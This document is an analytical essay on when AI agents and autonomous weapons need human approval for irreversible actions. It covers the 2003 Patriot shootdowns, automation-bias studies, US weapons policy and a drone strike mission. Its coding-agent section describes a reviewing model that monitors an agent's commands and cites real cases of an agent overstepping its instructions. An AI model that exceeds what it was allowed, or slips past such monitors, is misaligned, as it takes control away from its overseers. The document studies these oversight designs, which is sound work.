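A person reviewing that strike might recognise the school and refuse. Asking a person makes permanent errors less likely only if the person can tell bad requests from sound ones. Suppose a share x of the agent's requests rest on an error. The person refuses a fraction c of those requests, and a fraction f of the sound ones. The share of approved actions that still rest on an error is

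x(1 − c)/(x(1 − c) + (1 − x)(1 − f))

If c and f are equal, this equals x. For example, a reviewer who refuses one request in ten at random prevents the same proportion of right and wrong strikes, so the strikes that go ahead are no more likely to be right than those requested.

### Plans, engagements and supervision

People can approve an agent's actions in three ways, which differ in what the person can know when deciding:

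| Form | What the person can know | What may change afterwards | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a whole plan | The order, the route, the maps and the latest intelligence | The target moves, bystanders arrive, or the agent misidentifies something or changes the plan | The mission doesn't start |
| Approving each engagement (an attack on one target) | What the sensors show just before the attack | Whatever happens between the approval and the impact | The vehicle doesn't attack |
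| Supervising with the power to stop | The same, updated until the abort window closes | Whatever happens after that | The vehicle attacks |

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work (2021) explains two terms that engineers often use. A system with a human "in the loop" waits for the person to act before it continues. With a human "on the loop", the system acts on its own while the person watches and can intervene.

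Approving a plan is enough when little that matters can change afterwards. Work's examples include CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Nobody approved each attack, but there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, was designed to fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles of land for missile launchers, or a larger area after a shorter flight. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in large areas or long searches.

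The forms can be combined, as in the Fury demonstration, where a person approved the plan and then supervised. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) argues that policy should define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement process, rather than focusing too narrowly on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary cannot detect an error that the summary repeats. Suppose the agent mistakes a tractor for a military truck at step 26 of the strike mission, and at step 30 asks to attack "target 7, military truck, 94% confidence". The agent would send the same words about a real truck. The reviewer cannot tell the two requests apart and will refuse both equally often, so c equals f for this kind of error.

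If 535 of 10,000 requests are aimed at the wrong object, a reviewer who sees only summaries and refuses 5% of right and wrong requests alike leaves the share of wrong targets among approved requests at 5.4%. A reviewer who also sees the camera images might refuse 70% of the wrong requests and 5% of the right ones, which would lower that share to 1.8%. Ordinary software should send the images directly from the camera, because an agent that chooses them may choose ones that fit its mistake.

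The agent's explanation can also worsen a reviewer's judgment. Claude Code, a programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. When the developers added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the second model did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A person checking a target does need the camera image, which is the equivalent of tool output, because the mistake concerns what the image shows. But they could write down what they see before reading the agent's label.

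The reviewer also needs enough time to decide, and the request has to arrive while refusing can still change the outcome. Reviewers must be able to refuse in practice. If commanders punish a missed target but never a hasty approval, reviewers will learn to approve. The vehicle needs a default for when no answer comes, which for a bomb release is normally to keep the bomb.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

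During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, although people were at the controls both times. The Patriot is an air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

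The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. The battery sent a coded "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

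The inquiry found many contributory causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq had.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew didn't know about.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little idea of what else was in the air.
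- Patriot crews trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had not practised identifying false alarms.

The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, by which it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The summary doesn't state which firing mode the battery was in. It says that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found no negligence.

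After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

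Central Command gave a different account. It found that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch (The Washington Post, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). Each one's report of a missile made the other two more confident. The accounts also seem to disagree about blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, while Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if someone overruled the board.

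In Hawley's account, the second look failed because one order meant both "prepare" and "fire". The officer had the authority to refuse and used his judgement, but he either didn't know or didn't remember what his order would do. If Central Command is right, it failed because three groups of people took one another's mistake as confirmation.

### What the inquiries concluded

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, two of which (18%) were friendly aircraft. The other nine were ballistic missiles. Of the 11 targets, the computer had identified ten as ballistic missiles, one of them wrongly, and had misidentified the remaining one as an anti-radiation missile. These numbers are too small to give reliable rates, but they show why a crew needs to know how often each kind of alarm is false.

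The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that about 41,000 friendly flights took place alongside those nine missile engagements. The Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but missiles were so rare that almost a fifth of the engagements were mistakes. The board found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software, an arrangement that would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since no attacking missile caused damage or deaths in the defended areas.

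The Army's own board criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgement, and concluded that crews trained to that standard should not operate such a lethal system. Hawley traces the problem further back, to designers who automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether they could handle it. In his view, an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

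Requiring more approval did not fully solve the problem either. After the second shootdown, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came.

### A mistaken order in Afghanistan

People can make the same kind of mistake without a computer's advice. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. After twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility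 were his.

Ramos nevertheless argues that a machine should not make such decisions in close ground combat. He wants AI to inform the person who decides, and thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. In his view, soldiers use context to infer intent, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb, while software only compares patterns. He considers this a structural limit that more data will not remove.

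In his own case, an experienced leader with several sources that agreed still made a serious mistake, so it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes than machines. It better supports two of his other points, that software could help by looking for contradictions and that a human decision leaves someone who can answer for it. The second point is a reason to involve a person even if the person is no more accurate than a machine.

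Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air or on the open ocean, where he thinks objects are easier to tell apart. The Patriot cases are a reason for caution in the air too. Hawley describes the lower airspace where the Patriot operates as cluttered and ambiguous.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can erode a person's control over a system they nominally supervise.

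Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of partly or fully obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

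People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. For advice from AI, the model fitted to the data predicts that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

These rates don't measure automation bias directly, because switching is correct when the advice is right. The results for people who had done badly in the practice rounds are more useful. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the switches between a right and a wrong answer went from wrong to right, so they were following good and bad advice about equally. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% did.

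The participants were members of the public, and on average they got 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Trained operators would have more reason to trust their own judgment. The experiment also asked people for their own answer first. An operator who sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion, as the Patriot crews did, may be more easily influenced by it.

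### How people approve coding agents' requests

Programming agents provide much more data on approval, because they ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier figure was 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

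A controlled study tested attention more directly. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the model used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

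The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the model had missed, so adding their review to the model's automatic check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the model had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so the commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people too.

These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study probably understates how carefully an owner would check a command that could destroy valuable data. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

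In the earlier example, 10.7% of release requests rest on an error, a right release gains 1 and a wrong one loses 5. If a reviewer refuses 3% of sound requests, catching 13.6% of bad ones raises the expected value per request from 0.36 to 0.40, compared with 0.75 for the software gate in the previous section. Catching only 5% adds nothing, because the loss from refusing sound requests cancels the gain. If a wrong release does more harm, a reviewer can raise the expected value while catching a smaller share of bad requests.

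### Fewer requests, at the commit steps

If an agent asks permission for each of the 40 steps in the strike mission, the operator receives the 50th request early in the second mission, and that mission's bomb release is the 70th. If the agent asks only at the three commit steps, the second mission's bomb release is the fifth request, and the operator doesn't receive the 50th until the 17th mission. Most of the requests at other steps concern actions that somebody could still correct, so they would take up the operator's attention where it matters least.

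People also switch off requests that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A crew under pressure might likewise look for a setting that approves everything.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its single requests. This is some evidence that people take larger questions more seriously, but it doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

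Asking for approval less often will help if the number of requests wears people out, but it could make things worse if long idle periods dull their attention. When the Army began looking into the shootdowns, the general responsible asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and slow to work out again what is happening after a machine has been in charge.

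A drone operator who hears nothing between step 20 and step 30 would have only the few seconds before the release to understand the whole situation. One possible remedy is to send the target images when identification begins at step 23 and ask for the decision later, but this would need testing. A team could plant bad requests in simulated missions, ask one group of operators for approval at every step and another only at commit steps, and compare how many bad releases each group refuses over a full shift.

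### When people are the weaker check

People also misidentify targets when no automation is involved. Work cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those errors. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Work attributes this to commanders being overwhelmed by simultaneous threats and thinks better automated data processing might have prevented it.

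In a more recent case, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group of ships and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people didn't challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigation found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not restore his understanding of it.

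These cases show that a human decision is not safe by default, but they don't show that a machine would have done better. People made most of the errors in Afghanistan partly because they made most of the decisions, and a share of casualties is not an error rate per decision.

A well-tested machine has clear advantages on a narrow task. It doesn't tire, and the model that reviewed coding commands blocked as many commands late in a session as early on. Hawley criticizes the Patriot but thinks a high degree of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators.

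The reviewing model's mistakes suggest a limit to these advantages. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which a coding agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. Similarly, software for a drone might be better than a person at measuring a truck's shape but worse at judging whether an order to clear a road covers that truck.

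### A comparison that could settle it

To decide whether a step needs human approval, testers should compare complete arrangements of software and operator on the same cases. For the bomb release, these would be the software alone, a trained operator alone, the software with an operator who approves each release, and the software with an operator who can only stop a release. Another group of operators could see the agent's summary without the images, to measure how much worse they decide without them.

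The operators need the time, equipment and workload they would have on a real mission. The cases should include tractors, decoys, bystanders who arrive late and orders that don't quite cover the target. For each arrangement, the testers count wrong releases, refusals of correct releases and decisions made too late, then weight them using the values of H and B set beforehand.

If one arrangement releases wrongly in 2% of cases and another in 1%, a trial needs about 2,300 cases per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Trials with planted errors can be much smaller, since about 90 bad requests per arrangement are enough to tell an operator who catches half of them from one who catches 70%. But operators may look harder when half the requests are bad than when one in a hundred is, so at least some of the trials need a realistic mix.

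Whether human approval helps may depend on the step. At step 30, the bomb release, the operator might catch wrong targets that the software misses, and a delay of a few seconds might do little harm. At step 38, the drone is running out of charge and has to land somewhere. If the operator needs 20 seconds to compare fields, the best one may be out of reach by the time they answer, so asking for approval could make the landing worse.

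## Deciding which steps an agent must not take alone

Law, military policy and suppliers' terms all limit what a machine may decide, so a designer might not be free to let software attack alone, even if trials showed that it chose targets better than a trained operator. A government can change or ignore some of these limits more easily than others.

### The duty to call off an attack

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing law of armed conflict applies to them, including a rule that bears directly on the abort window. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.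 Russia, Ukraine and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists a similar duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

The duty arises only once the problem "becomes apparent", and the article does not specify to whom. In the earlier example of a diving munition, an operator with a good link could break off the attack if a person appeared while the munition was more than 340 metres from the truck. Within that distance, only onboard software could do so, and only if it recognised the person. If a drone has no link and its software looks only for trucks, a bystander cannot become apparent to the software, and the operator cannot stop the attack.

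The attacker may still have broken a rule even though nobody knew, because Article 57 also requires planners to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose means of attack that limit harm to civilians. Sending a drone that nobody can stop is a choice of means, so a cautious planner would use one only where little is likely to change before impact, as with the CAPTOR mine in deep water.

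### Military policy in the United States and Britain

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, orders an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Anyone applying the 2023 provisions to a real system should first check whether a newer text has replaced them.

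The 2023 directive bans no weapon outright. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it.
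- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets and decide when to fire.

A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The strike drone is semi-autonomous if its operator looks at the image of target 7 and selects that truck, but autonomous if the operator orders it to destroy any truck of a certain type in an area. A drone built to work both ways must meet the rules for autonomous weapons.

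Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will break off or ask the operator. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new review.

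The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, mainly supervised defences against very fast or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver doesn't cover the general requirement for human judgment.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, needs no further human input. The official's statement is accurate only if the "loop" includes the decision to activate the weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in US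 policy.

The directive also governs the use of force, not irreversible actions in general. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover an unarmed drone that makes a forced landing on a crowded sports ground. A designer who fully complied with the directive would still need a separate list of commit steps.

The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide gives engineering advice and does not override the directive. Under the guide, a "command entity" must be human, but that human can authorise either a person or software as the "control entity". Under OSP-8, people must therefore set or verify the criteria for a release but need not approve each release.

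The American phrase about human judgment is one of three policy formulations that The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists among Australia's coalition partners. British policy is similarly flexible about the human role. A 2022 policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates.

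Governments can change policies like these quickly. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a warning that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without congressional approval. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week after Trump's order with concerns about any rapid update that compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the existing directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

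### Proposals for binding limits

A bill approved by a US Senate committee would write parts of the directive into law. According to Arms Control Today, it would require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or end an attack, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. NOTUS reported that the bill would also bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill had not reached the Senate floor at the time of that report. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, but that it would be useful for Congress to require human decisions about force by law.

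International talks have produced less. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed negotiating such rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

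Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, along with supervision that leaves time to intervene. No state has to follow these proposals unless it agrees to.

### Limits set by AI companies

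In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to supply the company's models for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without any human involvement. He argued that current models were not reliable enough, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, so Anthropic's limit could change as models become more reliable.

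OpenAI also named autonomous weapons as a limit when it announced its agreement with the Pentagon that month. But the contract language it published barred its models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The 2023 directive often does not require a human to approve an attack, so the clause may prevent little. A revised directive could also change what the clause prevents. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud. This keeps them off a drone's onboard computer, but a cloud model could still plan a mission and delegate the attack to other models, much as the larger model in the Fury demonstration delegated its work.

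The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the dispute went to court. President Trump told *Time* in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). His June memorandum does not include that rule. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

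The memorandum names no company, but Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, say its contract rule is largely considered a response to the dispute with Anthropic. The government has a reasonable safety concern, since a supplier that switched off a model during a flight could cause a crash. But if suppliers cannot enforce limits, the limits have to be in the vehicle's own gates and its commanders' orders.

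### Agent loops and tested automation

People who argue about "machines" making lethal decisions often don't distinguish an open-ended agent loop from a fixed, fully tested function, such as a rocket's autonomous flight termination.

The directive's review process suits the fixed function much better than an agent that accepts orders in ordinary English. Testers must examine each new operating state of a weapon after its first operational tests, and a substantial change in missions or targets requires a new senior review. The agent can receive a new kind of mission every day, so reviewers would have to restrict its orders to those they had examined. With enough restrictions, the agent would become a fixed function that includes a language model.

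An agent can still contribute to an attack by planning the search, comparing images and proposing a target, while a person or a fixed function decides whether to release the weapon. From here on, "tested software" means a fixed function of this kind.

### Whether accuracy can justify a lethal decision

People tend to take one of three positions on letting machines make lethal decisions. Some would never allow it, however accurate the machine is. Others would allow it once a machine has proved reliable enough. A third group would allow it when jamming or speed prevents a human from deciding.

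Forbidding machines to decide when to release a bomb can lead to more deaths. Suppose trained operators bomb the wrong object in 2% of attacks and tested software does so in 0.1%. Over 1,000 attacks, keeping the operators in charge would lead to about 19 more wrong strikes. Anyone who defends the ban needs a reason that justifies those extra strikes.

The permanence of an action is a reason to assign it to whichever makes fewer mistakes, the operator or the software. It is not a reason to bar an agent from acting alone, because releasing a bomb is just as permanent when an operator does it.

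Unpredictability is a better objection, at least to agent loops. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that machine-learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so nobody can meet the law's requirement to fully predict or explain their choices in advance. But Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and commanders cannot fully predict their soldiers either. If trials showed that a system behaved consistently in the conditions where it would be used, this objection would be much weaker. It therefore supports the reliability position more than a permanent ban.

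Assigning responsibility is harder. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a drone that is out of contact kills someone in a way the commander could not foresee. The operators of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had selected a category of target rather than a specific victim. Others reply that a commander who deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does.

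A designer can narrow the gap by having a named person sign the target list, the permitted area and the expiry time, and by logging every decision. These records show who set the conditions, but that person still lacks criminal intent if they neither foresaw nor wanted the deaths. New law might solve that problem, though greater accuracy would not. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that field such weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

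Greater accuracy does not answer the objection that letting an agent decide to kill violates human dignity. On this view, killing a person is wrong if the decision was not made by someone who can understand what a life is worth. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate bill, told NOTUS that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The objection applies to attacks on people and on vehicles with people inside, but hardly to intercepting a missile. The ICRC makes a similar distinction in its proposal to ban targeting people.

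A critic could reply that human approval often involves little moral reflection. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and saw only a symbol on a screen. The people who would die in the 19 additional wrong strikes might also prefer the more accurate machine. But if people sometimes decide thoughtlessly, that is also a reason to give them more time and better information. Trials cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns what people owe one another. Someone who rejects the dignity objection has little reason to hold the no-machine position once the law has dealt with responsibility.

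### What demonstrated reliability would have to cover

The reliability position seems easy to satisfy. If operators err in 2% of attacks, 149 varied and independent trials without an error would show with 95% confidence that software errs less often than they do.

The trials support that conclusion only for the conditions they covered. Suppose software errs in 0.1% of attacks in tested conditions and 10% in other conditions, while operators err in 2% everywhere. The software then errs more often than the operators if more than about 19% of real attacks fall outside the tested conditions. An enemy has good reason to raise that share, for example by disguising military trucks as farm vehicles and parking real farm vehicles nearby. Evidence of reliability therefore goes out of date, which is a good reason for the directive's rule about new countermeasures.

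The trials also have to include the data the software receives. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A perfect image classifier would not have prevented this if its only task was to confirm that the building matched the one on the list.

No published evidence comes close to justifying control of a weapon by an agent loop on these terms. The measurements of how agents notice and repair their errors come from software work, where many agents did badly. Fixed functions for narrow tasks, such as intercepting missiles over the open sea, are much more likely to meet the standard.

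### The Bakhmut test and the argument from jamming

Ukraine's case for autonomy is mainly practical. Russian jamming often cuts the link to a drone as it approaches its target, so a drone that can finish the attack alone hits more often. Autonomy can also let one person direct many drones, which helps an army short of soldiers. Ukrainians can also argue that Russia already uses autonomous drones against them and that refusing to do the same would not protect Ukrainian civilians.

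Ukraine appears to have tested fully autonomous drones at least once. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing on 13 November 2026, places the test around 2024, though the news media didn't cover it until 2026. Ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that people had selected the area and AI had identified the targets in it.

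This is weak evidence for delegation. The claim that AI chose the targets comes from a manufacturer with a commercial interest in the technology. Two deaths from ten drones cannot be converted into an error rate without knowing what the other drones hit and who else was in the field. Kokhanovskyy's description also suggests that the drones relied on everyone in the area being a lawful target. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and nothing in his statement indicates that the drones could recognise them. The account also does not establish that jamming made human control impossible on that occasion, so the test may have shown only that the technology worked.

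Jamming is less often a barrier to a human decision than proponents of the necessity argument claim. If the operator selects a truck while the link still works, software can track it through the jamming and complete the attack. Under the directive, that weapon would be semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The necessity argument fully applies only if the link fails before anyone has seen the target and none of the alternatives would work.

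Even then, the necessity position needs much of the same evidence as the reliability position. In the earlier truck example, jamming that makes waiting pointless lowers the certainty required for acting at once from 94.3% to 83.3%. Jamming cannot lower the requirement further because it doesn't reduce the harm from hitting a tractor, so the software must still be reliable enough to provide 83.3% certainty.

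If a drone may attack autonomously whenever it loses its link, an enemy can remove the human from the decision by jamming the link. A broken antenna can have the same effect. People should therefore decide before launch whether the drone may attack without a link, which targets it may attack, and for how long.

The argument from speed has a different weakness, which is that it can support two opposite conclusions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when machines act faster than people can think. That could mean the machine should act without human approval, or that nobody should use a weapon at that speed where civilians are present. When a missile is about to hit a ship, the harm from inaction favours the first conclusion. When the target is a parked truck, the attacker has no need to hurry, which favours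 the second.

Speed is also a poor reason to use an agent loop, because a language model responds much more slowly than tested software. If a person is too slow to make a decision, the agent may well be too.

### Allocating the steps of the strike mission

The 40-step mission contains or could lead to ten kinds of decision. Each needs a check before its point of no return:

| Decision | Point of no return | Check needed |
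|---|---|---|
| Route planning | None before launch | The route avoids closed airspace and leaves enough charge to return |
| Transit | When the drone can no longer avoid an obstacle or get home | The controller watches for obstacles, and software keeps recalculating the charge |
| Flight beyond return range | Almost four minutes into the leg that begins at step 20 | A prepared field is within reach, or the owner has accepted the loss of the drone |
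| Search | None while the charge lasts | The drone stays in the search area and leaves on time |
| Target selection | The release, or the loss of the link if nobody could correct the choice afterwards | New evidence about the object, such as an image from another angle |
| Arming | The arming command, if nobody can make the bomb safe again | The drone is in the strike phase and a crash would not endanger people below |
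| Release | The release | All the gate's conditions, and confirmation that the object is the approved target |
| Abort | The end of the abort window | The command is genuine and leads to a safe state |
| Forced landing | When the drone lacks the charge to reach another field | The field is within reach and recent images show nobody on it |
| Repeat attack | The second release | A new authorisation based on images taken after the first strike |

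The three positions agree on more of these decisions than the public debate might suggest:

| Decision | No machine | Reliability | Necessity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | Agent | Agent | Agent | People can correct the plan before launch |
| Transit | Agent | Agent | Agent | Most errors cost only charge |
| Flight beyond return range | Operator, or agent within limits set before launch | Same | Same | The main loss is the drone, so its owner can decide how much risk to take |
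| Search | Agent | Agent | Agent | The drone can look again |
| Target selection | Operator | Tested software | Operator; tested software if there is no link | A wrong choice becomes permanent at the release |
| Arming | Tested software, after the operator approves the target | Tested software | Operator; tested software if there is no link | Arming harms nobody directly but makes a crash worse |
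| Release | Operator | Tested software | Operator; tested software if there is no link and people allowed this before launch | Nobody can recall the bomb |
| Abort | Operator, agent or tested software | Same | Same | A mistaken abort usually loses only an opportunity |
| Forced landing | Tested software; the operator may override it | Same | Same | The drone will come down whoever decides |
| Repeat attack | Operator | Tested software, if the trials included repeat attacks | Operator, unless the target is still an immediate threat | The first strike may have changed who is there |

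None of the positions allows the agent to decide on a release. The no-machine position excludes it on principle, and the necessity position excludes it because tested software can do the job faster. The reliability position excludes it for lack of evidence, but would allow it to take over more of these decisions if future trials covered its orders and surroundings well enough.

A drone with one bomb cannot make a repeat attack, but a drone with two could, as could a second drone following the first. A repeat attack deserves a separate decision because rescuers may have arrived and survivors may be wounded or surrendering. The agent's report that the first bomb missed should not be enough to authorize it, since an agent that misidentified the truck may also misread the damage.

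If a drone has no link, the no-machine position forbids the launch unless a person has already selected the specific target. Autonomous release without a link also conflicts with the two-message rule in the Pentagon's guides, because the drone cannot receive a message from outside. The crew could send the arming message before take-off, but they would lose the benefit of arming late.

### Changes that have the same effect as a release

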